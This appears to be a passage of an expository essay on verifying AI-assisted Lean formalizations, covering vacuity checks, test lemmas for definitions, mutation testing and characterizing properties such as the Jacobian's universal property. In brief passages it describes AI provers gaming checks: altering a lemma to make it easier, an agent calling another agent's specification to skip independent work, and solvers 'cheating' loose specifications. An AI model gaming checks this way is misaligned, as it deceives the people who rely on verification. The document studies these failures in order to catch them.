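The textbook mistakenly omits the condition n ≥ 2, and the first Lean version copied the omission. For n = 1, Lean computes n − 2 as 0, so the exponent is 1. With p = 3, the left side is 4, which does equal 1 modulo 3, so the statement is false. The automatic prover Aristotle found this counterexample. The subtraction checker should find the problem with less computation, since 2 ≤ n doesn't follow from 0 < n.

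Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran the checkers on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,300 problems in all, though many occur in several versions. They got 4,833 findings, including 1,518 unguarded divisions and 796 subtractions that might be cut off at zero. In 398 cases the checkers also produced a machine-checkable certificate that something was wrong. Half of these were axioms in a single benchmark, and 79 were counterexamples.

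The other findings are warnings. Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled 55 warnings from one benchmark by hand and judged 42 to be real problems. The 13 false alarms mostly had a guard in a place the checker couldn't detect, such as a type that contains only positive numbers. A language model can filter out some of these false alarms. Filtering with GPT-5.2 cut that benchmark's warnings from 427 to 277, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the filter removed no known real problems. This is hard to reconcile with their test in which GPT-5.2 dismissed 7 of the 42 real problems.

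The checkers cover a fixed list of operations that doesn't include integrals or the sizes of infinite sets, so they would miss the `MeanZero` definition above and the measure of chain length in Aria's definition of catenary rings.

#### Contradictory hypotheses

Another checker tries to derive a contradiction from a theorem's hypotheses. If it succeeds, the theorem is vacuous. This checker also relies on simple tactics, which easily refute "x < 0 and x > 0" but miss contradictions that take much mathematics to prove.

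The error can be quite ordinary. A problem in an early version of the benchmark CombiBench concerns an endless periodic word in two letters whose shortest period is N. The translator required that N be a period and that no smaller N′ be one. Written as a definition, the condition is:

```lean
def IsLeastPeriod (W : ℤ → Fin 2) (N : ℕ) : Prop :=
  Function.Periodic W N ∧ ∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N'
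```

But shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so in Lean 0 is a period of every word. Since 0 is smaller than every positive N, no positive N satisfies the condition. The problem also assumed N > 2ⁿ, which made its hypotheses contradictory, so a solver could prove the conclusion in a few lines without any combinatorics. CombiBench has since corrected the error by adding the condition 0 < N′.

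### Replacing the goal

If a solver has already found a proof, there is another way to look for contradictory hypotheses. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, take the finished proof, replace the theorem's conclusion with a proposition about which Lean knows nothing, and compile again. Suppose a solver has proved this:

```lean
theorem odd_claim (x : ℤ) (h₁ : x < 0) (h₂ : 0 < x) : x ^ 2 = 7 :=
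  absurd h₁ (lt_asymm h₂)
```

The check keeps the hypotheses and the proof but changes the conclusion:

```lean
opaque VacQ : Prop

theorem odd_claim' (x : ℤ) (h₁ : x < 0) (h₂ : 0 < x) : VacQ :=
  absurd h₁ (lt_asymm h₂)
```

The proof still compiles with `VacQ` as the goal instead of x² = 7. The file contains no facts about `VacQ`, so a proof of it can only come from a contradiction among the hypotheses. A proof of x² = 7 that didn't rely on such a contradiction would have used some fact about squares, and would fail when the goal changed.

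#### The zeros of the Fresnel integral

Mei and Douglas built the check because of one bad case. They were formalizing a reference work on special functions, the NIST *Digital Library of Mathematical Functions*, which has an entry on the zeros of the Fresnel integral

$$C(z) = \int_0^z \cos\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}t^2\right)dt.$$

The entry lists the zeros z₁, z₂, … in the first quadrant of the complex plane (positive real and imaginary parts) in order of increasing absolute value, and gives approximate formulas for zₙ when n is large. The Lean version assumed that every zₙ is a zero in the first quadrant, that every such zero is in the list, and that the real parts strictly increase, instead of the absolute values.

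These assumptions contradict each other:

1. Far out in the first quadrant, the zeros get closer and closer to the real axis, so their imaginary parts approach 0.
2. If x + iy is a zero, its mirror image y + ix is one too.
3. The mirror images of the far-out zeros therefore have real parts as close to 0 as we like.
4. But the list contains every zero and its real parts increase, so no zero has a smaller real part than the first one listed.

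The theorem was therefore vacuous, but its proof compiled. A language model that compared the theorem with the source called it faithful, as did all the other judges that Mei and Douglas tried.

Copying the source's ordering would not have fixed it. A zero and its mirror image have the same absolute value, so a list containing both can't be strictly increasing in absolute value either. A correct version has to choose one zero from each pair, for instance by requiring x > y.

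The new check flags this theorem, and none of the judges did. But Mei and Douglas designed the check to catch this contradiction after people reviewing the proof had found it, so we can't infer from this case how many other errors the check would find.

#### How much the check finds

Mei and Douglas also made 20 faulty statements by adding impossible hypotheses. The vacuity check flagged none of them, probably because it needs a finished proof and these had none. The language-model judges caught nearly all 20, so these contradictions were presumably much cruder than the Fresnel one. On a larger panel, the check flagged 2 of 184 faulty statements.

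Rerunning a finished proof with a changed goal can miss conflicting hypotheses. If a solver proves the conclusion without using the conflict, the proof fails on the new goal and the theorem passes the check. The same can happen if the proof rewrites the goal before deriving the contradiction.

A simpler part of the check, which doesn't need to be given a proof, tests whether one of Lean's trivial methods proves the statement outright. It can flag correct theorems, since some are that easy to prove. On three outside datasets, the two parts together raised 39 flags, of which 21 were false alarms.

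The vacuity check is part of a strict filter that also includes a language-model review and a numerical test. On Mei and Douglas's dataset, 4.8% of the statements that passed the filter were wrong, compared with 15.7% when GPT-5.5 judged alone. The filter also rejected 45% of the correct statements, compared with 18% for GPT-5.5 alone. The vacuity check rarely flagged a statement, so most of the improvement must come from the review and the numerical test.

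### Three checks for a definition

A vacuity check asks whether anything satisfies a theorem's hypotheses. A translator can ask the same of a new definition before any theorem exists, and can ask for two more proofs:

1. Some object satisfies the definition.
2. Some object doesn't.
3. A non-trivial example, which the translator chooses from the informal concept, satisfies it.

The checks take the definition, plus an example for the third check, and produce three short proofs for Lean's kernel to verify. A definition that nothing satisfies fails the first check, and one that everything satisfies fails the second.

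The first two checks are not enough. Take the wrong definition of a Sidon set from above, which forgets that x + y = y + x and so allows at most one element. The empty set satisfies it, because there are no elements to test, and {1, 2, 3} doesn't:

```lean
example : ∃ A, IsSidon A :=
  ⟨∅, by simp [IsSidon]⟩

example : ∃ A, ¬ IsSidon A :=
  ⟨{1, 2, 3}, fun h =>
    absurd (at_most_one h 1 (by simp) 2 (by simp)) (by decide)⟩
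```

Both answers are even correct for real Sidon sets. The third check exposes the mistake. The set {1, 2, 5, 7} is a Sidon set, but nobody can prove it from this definition, and a solver can prove the opposite:

```lean
example : ¬ IsSidon {1, 2, 5, 7} :=
  fun h => absurd (at_most_one h 1 (by simp) 2 (by simp)) (by decide)
```

Running the solver on both the claim and its negation is useful. Failure to prove the claim might only mean that the solver is weak, but a proof of the negation means that the definition or the example is wrong.

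Google DeepMind's *FormalConjectures.ForMathlib.Combinatorics.Basic*, a file of auxiliary definitions, contains a correct version that makes an exception for the order of the two numbers. This version satisfies all three checks. For {1, 2, 5, 7}, the proof is a finite calculation over the 256 choices of a, b, c and d.

The example should ideally come from the literature, so that it doesn't share the translator's misunderstanding. For instance, *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets* (2025) uses the set {1, 2, 4, 8, 13}. The example should also be larger or more complicated than cases that satisfy almost any version of the definition, such as a one-element set here.

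The three checks give these results for some of the wrong definitions above:

| Wrong definition | Something satisfies it | Something doesn't | A non-trivial example does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A king who must also beat themselves | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| "Reductive" in Claude's first draft | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Sidon set, with no exception for order | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Least period, with 0 allowed as a period | Passes | Passes | Fails |
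| Sidon set, with only four different numbers tested | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| `MeanZero`, with no condition that the integral converges | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The least-period definition is almost empty, but N = 0 satisfies it, since 0 is a period and no natural number is smaller. A solver asked for any example would return 0, so the definition would pass the first check. It fails the third check on the word *ababab…*, whose shortest period is 2.

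The last two definitions are too broad, but they pass every check because the second check accepts any non-example, however easy. A definition that tests only four different numbers still rejects {1, 2, 3, 4}, since 1 + 4 = 2 + 3. To expose the error, the translator would have had to think of {1, 2, 3}, which the definition wrongly accepts. For `MeanZero`, the non-example that exposes the error is the Cauchy distribution. A near miss is a much better test than an arbitrary non-example, but choosing one takes some knowledge of how a definition of the concept can go wrong.

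#### Definitions of single objects

Some definitions describe one object instead of a property. One of the algebra exercises needs the Frobenius group of order 20, which mathlib lacks. Lee and colleagues defined it by two generators, u and v, and three relations:

$$u^4 = 1, \qquad v^5 = 1, \qquad uvu^{-1} = v^2.$$

Such a definition always produces a group, but a mistake in a relation can make the group smaller than intended. Suppose the translator types u³ instead of u⁴. Applying the third relation three times gives v = u³vu⁻³ = v⁸, so v⁷ = 1. Since v⁵ = 1 as well, v = 1, and only the three powers of u are left. Lean still accepts the definition. One can still prove that the group has more than one element, but not that v ≠ 1.

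### What researchers have tested on definitions

Most of the published results are about theorem statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues checked benchmarks of problems to prove, and their counts don't separate the few auxiliary definitions from the rest. Their method could run on a definition, but it would probably give more false alarms, because a definition often leaves a condition such as b ≠ 0 to the theorems that use it.

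Mei and Douglas likewise tested theorem statements. Their numerical test compares the two sides of an identity at sample points, and they exempt definitions from it. The test doesn't check definitions indirectly either, because it replaces each special function in the Lean code with the matching function from mpmath, a Python library. If the Lean definition of the Fresnel integral lacked the factor π/2, the test would still use mpmath's correct version, and every identity would pass.

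There is little published evidence on definitions themselves. Lee and colleagues counted a few dozen placeholders, and Porto examined seven files. Firsching and colleagues ask contributors to their collection to prove some test lemmas about each new definition they add, a more thorough version of the third check. They report the number of these lemmas, but not how many wrong definitions the lemmas caught.

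None of these studies planted errors in correct definitions and counted how many the three checks found. The argument for the checks therefore rests mostly on logic, and it is unknown how often they catch the errors that current models make.

### When nobody can prove that a definition is empty

If a solver proves that nothing satisfies a definition, the definition is empty. If it tries and fails, we have learned very little. Consider this one:

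```lean
def IsFermatExponent (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  3 ≤ n ∧ ∃ a b c : ℕ, 0 < a ∧ 0 < b ∧ 0 < c ∧ a ^ n + b ^ n = c ^ n
```

Suppose a definition calls an integer n > 2 a Fermat exponent if aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for some positive integers a, b and c. No number satisfies this definition, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove that. An automatic checker that tries a few tactics for a few seconds will find no contradiction, so a theorem that begins "for every Fermat exponent n" will pass as non-vacuous.

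For some definitions, a solver could search forever and find neither an example nor a proof that none exists. Suppose we call a set of real numbers intermediate if it is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all real numbers. The claim that no such set exists is the continuum hypothesis, which Lean's axioms neither prove nor refute (if they are consistent).

A solver's failure to refute a definition is better evidence that the definition is sound when the solver is strong. Firsching and colleagues regularly run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, on their whole collection, looking for both proofs and disproofs. When people inspect the results, they mostly find errors in the formal statements. But even a strong solver may fail on a new definition because it lacks lemmas about it, as TaoBench showed for weaker solvers. To measure how informative a solver's failure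 is, one could first give it definitions of similar difficulty that are known to be empty and count how many it refutes.

Constructing an example proves that a definition can be satisfied, but it can be a large project. The LeBrun–Salamon conjecture is that the only positive quaternion-Kähler manifolds, a class of curved spaces, are the known examples, called Wolf spaces. If the Lean definition accidentally excluded every manifold, the formal theorem would be vacuous. Daura Serrano and colleagues acknowledge that they have only indirect evidence against this. AI agents audited the code as they wrote it, and the team has been replacing results assumed from the literature with Lean proofs, but neither step produces a manifold that satisfies the definition.

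Constructing a single Wolf space in Lean would prove that the definition isn't empty. Daura Serrano and colleagues want to construct every Wolf space in the dimensions that their theorem covers, which would also rule out a definition that accepts one or two familiar manifolds but wrongly excludes the rest. They rank this above removing more of the assumed results, but they haven't done it yet.

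## Testing a definition by proving lemmas about it

A translator can test a definition by listing facts that any correct definition must satisfy and then trying to prove them from the new one. The examples and non-examples above are tests of this kind, and so are general facts such as "every subset of a Sidon set is a Sidon set". Programmers test programs in much the same way, since they rarely prove them correct. They write unit tests, such as "sorting 3, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3", and run them after every change.

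Firsching and colleagues make the same comparison with unit tests in the guide to their collection of conjectures. By late 2026 the collection had grown to 7,559 statements, of which they count 2,144 as tests and 608 as basic theory about new definitions. Contributors have proved 98% of both kinds. Many of the tests are finite claims that Lean can settle by calculation.

Two definitions that they had to repair show what a simple test can find. The first was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as 1 + *x* + 3*x*²:

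```lean
def Polynomial.HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every natural number `i`, and the coefficients above the degree are 0, which is even. So no polynomial satisfies the definition. Trying to prove that 1 + *x* satisfies it would have revealed the problem.

The second was about groups of polynomial growth. A group has polynomial growth if, for some constants *C* and *d*, the number of elements that are products of at most *n* generators is at most *Cn*ᵈ. The Lean version required this for every natural number *n*, including 0. For *n* = 0 the count is 1 (the identity), but *C* · 0ᵈ is 0 unless *d* = 0. So *d* must be 0, which means the count never exceeds *C* and the group is finite. With this definition, one could still have proved that every finite group has polynomial growth, but not that the integers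 do.

### How Theo uses test lemmas

Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Library*, describe Theo, a system that makes test lemmas a routine part of translation. The user supplies a research paper. A Claude Code session, called the orchestrator, then directs a number of agents:

1. An extractor finds the main theorem, along with every definition and assumption needed to understand it.
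2. A type planner lists the concepts that mathlib lacks. The orchestrator works through them in order, so that each definition can use the earlier ones.
3. For each concept, a lemma planner writes down well-known facts in ordinary language. It does this before any Lean code for the concept exists, and it keeps the facts general instead of fitting them to the paper's theorem.
4. Several type formalizers work on the concept in parallel. Each writes a definition, revises it in exchanges with a faithfulness judge, translates the lemmas into Lean and tries to prove them.
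5. A tool called Claim Check puts the original statement of each lemma back into the prover's file and compiles it again, in case the prover changed the lemma to make it easier.
6. An "auctioneer" ranks the candidates by the share of lemmas proved, the judge's verdict and the length of the code. If none is good enough, the orchestrator starts more attempts.

Once all the concepts are defined, another agent states the theorem. If it can't state it faithfully, it reports why, and the orchestrator can add or revise a concept. Aria, by contrast, checks meaning only once, at the end.

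It is sensible to choose the lemmas before writing the definition, because a model can easily pick facts that happen to fit a definition it has already written. It also helps to keep the lemmas general. Lemmas about all catenary rings could have exposed Aria's unnecessary Noetherian condition, but lemmas fitted to its theorem would not have.

The faithfulness judge runs four checks comparing Lean code with its informal source. In two, an agent that sees only the code translates it into ordinary language, and the judge compares the translation with the source. In the other two, a model compares the code with the source directly. Each pair uses two different models. A final agent reviews every reported discrepancy, and one confirmed error is enough to reject the code.

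Before these steps, a program strips the comments from the code, because a comment describing what the code should mean could mislead the judge. Names can also mislead. An agent that translates `radical_trivial : True` back as "the radical is trivial" would hide the mistake that Buzzard found in Claude's reductive-group draft.

### Seven research papers

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues ran Theo on seven papers. Five are from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and two are OpenAI manuscripts, including a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture in graph theory. Human experts checked that the formal statements matched the papers, and Theo then proved them. Two of the developments use only Lean's standard axioms, and the others each assume one to three further results.

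The papers needed a fair number of new definitions. For a theorem about recovering a string of probabilities from damaged copies, Theo wrote eleven, including the probability distribution of the copies and two distances between strings.

Another paper, on where to place a facility that serves *n* points in space, shows that the coordinate-wise median is at most a certain factor worse than the best location. When *n* is even there can be many medians, so Theo defined "*m* is a median of these points" as a property instead of choosing one, and the bound covers all of them. Theo also proved that the factor can't be improved. These proofs test whether the definition of "median" is too narrow or too broad, much as the Fermat proof tested the definition of "modular".

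This is good evidence that the whole process, with people in it, can produce usable definitions for research papers. We don't know how much the test lemmas contributed, because Soltani Moakhar and colleagues don't report a run without the lemma step, how many definitions failed that step, or which errors the experts found. The judge, the parallel attempts or the people could have contributed most. For at least one of the papers, a computer scientist with limited knowledge of Lean interacted with the system during the process.

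Theo also proved all 32 problems in a random sample from PutnamBench, a set of competition problems. People had already written the problem statements in Lean, so this result is not evidence about definitions.

### What a failed proof means

According to Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, if the prover can't prove a test lemma, the definition is either wrong or badly written, but there are at least two other possible explanations.

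An attempt to prove a lemma can fail because the lemma is false. While formalizing one of the STOC papers, Theo got stuck on a lemma in the published proof and then found a counterexample to it, a family of eleven subsets of a 13-element set. Experts confirmed the gap. The fault was in the paper's lemma, not in Theo's definitions, and the theorem itself may still be true. This lemma was a step in the theorem's proof rather than a test of a definition, but a test lemma copied from the literature can also be false.

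The prover may also be too weak. In TaoBench, provers that did well with mathlib's definitions often failed on equivalent exercises with unfamiliar ones.

A definition can also be correct but awkward to use. *Benchmarking Testing in Automated Theorem Proving* (Kim, Han and Hwang, 2026) removed 2,206 declarations one at a time from existing Lean projects and had models rewrite them from natural-language descriptions. Most were theorems, but some were definitions. A rewritten declaration passed if every later theorem that depended on it still compiled. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the 18 models, 80% of the declarations compiled but only 39% passed. On a harder subset of 389, the figures were 46% and 4.5%.

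Kim and colleagues treat this gap as a measure of wrong meaning, but some of it probably comes from differences in form. For example, suppose the original definition of congruence modulo *n*, one of their targets, is that *n* divides *a* − *b*, and a model writes that *n* divides *b* − *a*. The two are equivalent, but an existing proof that unfolds the definition and relies on the form *a* − *b* can still break. Theo largely avoids this because its prover writes new proofs for each candidate.

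A disproof is much more informative than a failed proof, because it means the definition or the Lean version of the lemma is wrong. Theo's ranking by share of lemmas proved counts disproofs and failed proofs the same. A candidate with nine lemmas proved and the tenth disproved scores 90%, and so does a candidate whose tenth lemma is unproved. The second candidate may be fine, but the first needs fixing unless the Lean lemma is wrong.

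A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this test depends on the prover. Suppose that 10 of 100 definitions are wrong, that one kind of test lemma is false for half of the wrong ones, and that the prover succeeds on 80% of true lemmas.

- Of the 90 correct definitions, 18 fail the test because the prover is too weak.
- Of the 10 wrong ones, 5 fail because the lemma is false, and 1 more because the prover is too weak.

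So only 6 of the 24 failures, or 25%, come from wrong definitions. With a prover that succeeds on 98% of true lemmas, wrong definitions account for 74% of failures. But about 5% of the definitions that pass are wrong with either prover. A stronger prover makes failures more informative, but the translator needs better lemmas to catch the wrong definitions that still pass.

### Which lemmas catch the Sidon errors

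Proving a lemma rules out only the definitions for which the lemma is false. The two wrong definitions of a Sidon set from earlier show how much the choice of lemmas matters. The first doesn't allow for the fact that *x* + *y* = *y* + *x*, so only sets with at most one element satisfy it. The second compares two sums only when all four numbers in them are different, so it accepts {1, 2, 3} even though 1 + 3 = 2 + 2.

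*Basic Sidon sets results* lists the elementary facts in the first four rows of the table. Google DeepMind's *FormalConjecturesForMathlib.Combinatorics.Basic* contains the next two and the one about subsets. "Fails" means the lemma is false for that definition, so a strong enough solver could disprove it.

| Test lemma | Order forgotten | Only four different numbers tested |
|---|---|---|
| The empty set is a Sidon set | Passes | Passes |
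| Every one-element set is a Sidon set | Passes | Passes |
| Every subset of a Sidon set is a Sidon set | Passes | Passes |
| In a commutative group with *M* elements, a Sidon set with *m* elements has *m*(*m* − 1) ≤ *M* | Passes | Fails |
| A Sidon set contains at most two terms of any three-term arithmetic progression | Passes | Fails |
| Every finite, non-empty Sidon set of natural numbers stays Sidon when some new number is added | Fails | Passes |
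| {1, 2, 5, 7} is a Sidon set | Fails | Passes |
| {1, 2, 3} is not a Sidon set | Passes | Fails |
| A set is Sidon exactly when all differences between two different members are different | Fails | Fails |

All four elementary facts hold for the first wrong definition, so a translator who tested only those facts would accept a definition under which no Sidon set has two elements.

As expected from the table of theorem forms, lemmas about the existence of Sidon sets expose the definition that is too narrow. The lemma about adding a number is especially useful because applying it repeatedly produces Sidon sets of every size. Under the narrow definition, it fails at the first step, when it extends {1} to {1, *m*} with *m* ≠ 1, because `at_most_one` implies that *m* = 1. Restrictions and non-examples expose a definition that is too broad. A translator who doesn't know which way a definition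 might be wrong needs both kinds of lemma.

The last row catches both errors because it compares the definition with an independent description of the same sets. For some concepts, a few properties determine the object completely, but most lists of test lemmas also hold for other definitions.

#### A test that misses zero

Alexeev and Mixon (2025), in *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, found an error that some reasonable tests would have missed. A perfect difference set modulo *v* is a set in which every non-zero remainder modulo *v* is the difference of exactly one ordered pair of members. For example, {1, 2, 4} is a perfect difference set modulo 7. Erdős conjectured that every finite Sidon set can be extended to a perfect difference set modulo some *v*, but Alexeev and Mixon proved that {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} can't be.

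The conjecture already had a Lean statement in the collection of Firsching and colleagues, but that statement accidentally allowed *v* = 0. In Lean, the integers modulo 0 are the integers, and every finite Sidon set extends to an infinite perfect difference set of integers. So the formal statement was true, although the conjecture is false.

Alexeev and Mixon added the condition *v* ≠ 0 and proved two facts as "consistency checks". One is the last row of the table. The other is that every perfect difference set is a Sidon set. Both are sensible tests, but neither would have revealed the original error, because the first doesn't involve *v* and the second is also true for *v* = 0.

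Counting gives a better test. A perfect difference set with *m* members has *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of different members, one for each of the *v* − 1 non-zero remainders. This suggests the following lemma:

$$m(m-1) = v - 1.$$

But if the translator writes it with natural numbers and uses `Set.ncard` for *m*, it holds for *v* = 0 too. An infinite set has `ncard` 0, and Lean computes 0 − 1 as 0, so both sides are 0. The translator has to write the lemma as

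$$m(m-1) + 1 = v,$$

which becomes 1 = 0 when *v* = 0. A test lemma can pick up arbitrary values just as a definition can.

#### Measuring how strong a set of tests is

Programmers measure how strong their tests are by making small changes to a correct program and counting how many of these "mutants" the tests reject. *SWE-Proof* (2026) applies this method to formal specifications, which are exact descriptions of what a program must do. With Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, the specifications rejected 8,713 mutants and accepted 177. An accepted mutant doesn't always mean the specification is weak, since the change may affect something the specification deliberately leaves open.

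A translator could apply mutation testing to a definition by deleting a condition, replacing "and" with "or" or changing < to ≤, and checking whether some test lemma becomes false. The two wrong Sidon definitions are mutants of the correct one, and the four elementary facts rule out only one of them. Testing a definition this way takes more work than testing a program, because the solver has to disprove a lemma for each mutant, and failing to prove the lemma doesn't show that it is false.

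Mutants can be useful even if the translator's definition is wrong. If both the definition and one of its mutants pass every test, the translator can look for an object on which they disagree and decide whether it should satisfy the definition. Deciding whether {1, 2, 3} should count as a Sidon set, for example, is much easier than deciding whether a page of Lean is faithful.

### When one model writes both the definition and the tests

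Suppose a model mistakenly defines a Sidon set by comparing the sums of two pairs only when all four numbers are different. It then proves the test lemma "{1, 2, 3} is a Sidon set". Every test passes because the lemmas and the definition contain the same mistake.

Theo's practice of choosing lemmas first stops the model from fitting the lemmas to its code, but a wrong belief about the concept can still affect both. Claude Opus 4.8 did most of the work in the runs on research papers. The judge's second model gives some protection, although it may have learned the same mistake.

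Using lemmas from a textbook is probably the best low-effort remedy. The pages after a definition usually contain examples, non-examples and basic propositions, written by somebody who understood the concept. But the textbook definition must be of the same concept, and Alexeev and Mixon warn that "Sidon set" means something entirely different in harmonic analysis. Published facts can also omit conditions. The facility paper gives two bounds for a version of the problem with a parameter *c*, but they can fail when *cn* isn't a whole number, so Theo added the assumption that it is. A translator who assumes every published fact is true might change a correct definition to satisfy a false lemma.

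A second model can write the lemmas instead. In the reductive-group experiment, Codex found that Claude's first draft made every group reductive. But agreement between two models may be less independent than it appears. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one agent writes a formal specification of some eligibility rules, and another is supposed to work out the rules independently and write a program that the verifier can check against the specification. The second agent can skip this work by having its program call the first agent's formal rule directly, and the verifier will still accept the program. The researchers therefore search for such calls and also test the agreed specifications with mutants. The equivalent precaution for test lemmas is to show the second model only the informal concept, not the first model's definition.

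The third option is to ask a person. Matthew Ballard, in the thread that Asher started, thought there was "no way you are getting something useful without tests", and asked Buzzard what one should be able to prove from a definition of reductive groups. Buzzard named their full classification, but proving that would take far more work than writing the definition. Simpler facts would have been enough to reject Claude's drafts. For example, the group of invertible upper triangular 2 × 2 matrices is not reductive, but it counts as reductive under both drafts. An expert can supply a fact like this in a minute without reading any Lean.

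Somebody still has to check that the Lean version of the fact matches what the expert had in mind. The Liquid Tensor Experiment made this easier with a folder of examples for the main concepts in its final theorem. According to a Lean community blog post, the team wrote the examples as "sanity checks" on its definitions and tried to make the files readable for mathematicians with very little experience of Lean, so that they could judge the definitions by how they behave.

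## Fixing an object by its characterizing properties

Several possible definitions usually satisfy a given list of test lemmas. For some objects, though, mathematicians know a short list of properties that only one object has. A translator can then leave the body of the definition as `sorry`, state the properties, and let the solver supply any construction that satisfies them.

The greatest common divisor is a small example. If mathlib lacked it, a translator could write:

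```lean
def myGcd (a b : ℕ) : ℕ := sorry

theorem myGcd_left (a b : ℕ) : myGcd a b ∣ a := sorry
theorem myGcd_right (a b : ℕ) : myGcd a b ∣ b := sorry
theorem myGcd_greatest (a b d : ℕ) (ha : d ∣ a) (hb : d ∣ b) :
    d ∣ myGcd a b := sorry
```

It makes no difference to the reader whether the solver fills the hole with Euclid's algorithm or a slow search, because only one function has all three properties. Suppose *g* and *g*′ are both possible values for the same *a* and *b*. Then *g* is a common divisor, so it divides *g*′ by the third property, and *g*′ divides *g* for the same reason. Two natural numbers that divide each other are equal, so *g* = *g*′.

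The reader still has to check the properties. Without the third one, a solver could define `myGcd` to return 1 for every *a* and *b*. If the translator had written `d ≤ myGcd a b` in its place, no definition would satisfy the properties, because every number divides 0, so 0 and 0 have no largest common divisor.

A list of properties that is too strong is fairly harmless here, because the solver has to fill the hole with an example that satisfies it. If the translator had instead proved a theorem about "any function with these properties", an impossible list would have made the theorem vacuous. A list that is too weak is more dangerous, because the solver can choose any object that satisfies it.

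### Curves, genus and Jacobians

The best-known use of this method in Lean is for the Jacobian of a curve. A curve here is the one-dimensional set of solutions to some polynomial equations, including points at infinity, with no corners. If the solutions are complex numbers, the curve has two real dimensions and looks like a closed surface, called a compact Riemann surface. Its genus is the number of holes. A sphere has genus 0, and a torus, the surface of a doughnut, has genus 1.

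The Jacobian of a curve is a space in which the curve's points can be added, though there is usually no sensible way to add them on the curve itself. Its elements are formal sums of points whose coefficients add up to 0, such as *P* + *Q* − 2*R*. Two sums count as the same element if their difference consists of the zeros minus the poles of a rational function on the curve. Once we fix a base point *P*, every point *x* of the curve gives an element *x* − *P*, which is 0 when *x* = *P*. The dimension of the Jacobian is the genus of the curve. The Jacobian of a sphere is a single point, and a torus is its own Jacobian.

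The Jacobian is an abelian variety, which means that it is smooth and connected, has no missing points, and has an addition given by polynomial formulas. Those formulas are hard to write down. Urbanik reports in a thesis that the literature had no explicit equations for both an abelian variety and its group law in any dimension above two. A reader would therefore much rather check a property of the Jacobian than a construction of it.

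### The algebraic challenge

A discussion on the Lean community's chat server led to two versions of the problem. The algebraic one, *Jacobian of a smooth proper curve (Merten challenge)*, allows curves over any field *k*. It leaves the solver to fill in the genus, the Jacobian, its group structure and the map from the curve. The solver also has to prove that the Jacobian is an abelian variety whose dimension is the genus, and that the map takes *P* to 0.

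So far the solver can cheat. It can say that every curve has genus 0 and that every Jacobian is a single point, and all of these conditions hold. One more property prevents this. Leaving out the conditions on `C` and `A`, it amounts to this:

```lean
theorem universal (P : 𝟙_ _ ⟶ C) (u : C ⟶ A) (hu : P ≫ u = η[A]) :
    ∃! g : Jacobian C ⟶ A, ofCurve P ≫ g = u := sorry
```

Here `P` is a rational point of the curve, meaning a point with coordinates in *k*, and `A` is any abelian variety. The symbol `≫` means "followed by", `η[A]` is the zero of `A`, and `∃!` means "there is exactly one". So every map from the curve to an abelian variety that takes *P* to 0 factors through the Jacobian in exactly one way. This is the universal property of the Jacobian, which the informal solution on the problem page calls "the no-cheating clamp". Taking a single point as the Jacobian would violate this property,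 because any map that factors through a point is constant, and a curve of genus 1 has a non-constant map to an abelian variety, namely the identity map to itself.

To show that the property determines the Jacobian, suppose two solvers submit *J* and *J*′, with maps φ and φ′ from the curve that both take *P* to 0.

1. Since *J*′ is an abelian variety, the property of *J* gives exactly one map *g* from *J* to *J*′ with φ′ = *g* ∘ φ.
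2. Likewise, the property of *J*′ gives exactly one map *h* from *J*′ to *J* with φ = *h* ∘ φ′.
3. Combining the two gives

$$(h \circ g) \circ \varphi = h \circ \varphi' = \varphi = \mathrm{id} \circ \varphi.$$

4. So φ factors through *J* both by *h* ∘ *g* and by the identity. The property allows only one such factorization, so *h* ∘ *g* is the identity. The same argument shows that *g* ∘ *h* is the identity on *J*′.

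Hence *g* is an isomorphism, and the only one that matches φ with φ′. It also respects addition, because any map between abelian varieties that takes 0 to 0 does. The genus is fixed too, since it must equal the dimension of the Jacobian.

The argument uses "exactly one" twice. If the translator had written only "there is a *g*", a solver could have submitted *J* × *J* with the map *x* ↦ (φ(*x*), 0), and doubled the genus to match. Every *u* would still factor through it, but in many ways, because the condition would not restrict how *g* acts on the second coordinate.

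According to lean-eval's leaderboard, Axiom Math's prover had solved this challenge by November 2026. lean-eval requires a solution to be correct, but its code need not be readable. That rule does little harm where the properties determine the object, but it would be a poor one for a definition that people have to read in order to trust.

### Curves without rational points

The universal property begins with a rational point *P*, and some curves have none. Take

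$$x^4 + y^4 + z^4 = 0$$

over the rational numbers, where (*x* : *y* : *z*) are projective coordinates, so they can't all be 0. A sum of three fourth powers of rational numbers is 0 only if all three are 0, so the curve has no rational points. Its genus is 3.

For a curve with no rational point, the map from the curve and its universal property impose no condition. The Jacobian only has to be an abelian variety whose dimension equals the genus as the solver defines it. A solver could therefore use the true genus and Jacobian when the curve has a rational point, and 0 and a single point when it doesn't. Lean accepts definitions by cases, and these definitions satisfy every property in the challenge.

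With that solution, the curve above has genus 0 over the rationals. If we add a number ζ with ζ⁴ = −1 to the rationals, the curve gains the point (1 : ζ : 0) and its genus becomes 3, although the true genus doesn't change when the field grows. The sentence "some curve of genus 3 over the rationals has no rational point" is true, but a solver could disprove its Lean version.

A translator could close this gap by using differences of points. Even a curve without rational points has a map from pairs of its points to its Jacobian that takes (*x*, *y*) to *x* − *y*, and so takes every pair (*x*, *x*) to 0. The translator would require that any map from pairs of points to an abelian variety factors uniquely through this one if it takes every pair (*x*, *x*) to 0. The four steps above then work without mentioning *P*.

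### The Mordell–Lang statement

Whether the gap matters depends on the theorem. The 2021 theorem of Dimitrov, Gao and Habegger, which the *Annals* team stated on top of Merten's challenge, is about curves *C* of genus *g* ≥ 2 over a number field *F*, a finite extension of the rationals. If the degree of *F* is at most *d*, then

$$\#C(F) \le c(g,d)^{\,1+\rho}.$$

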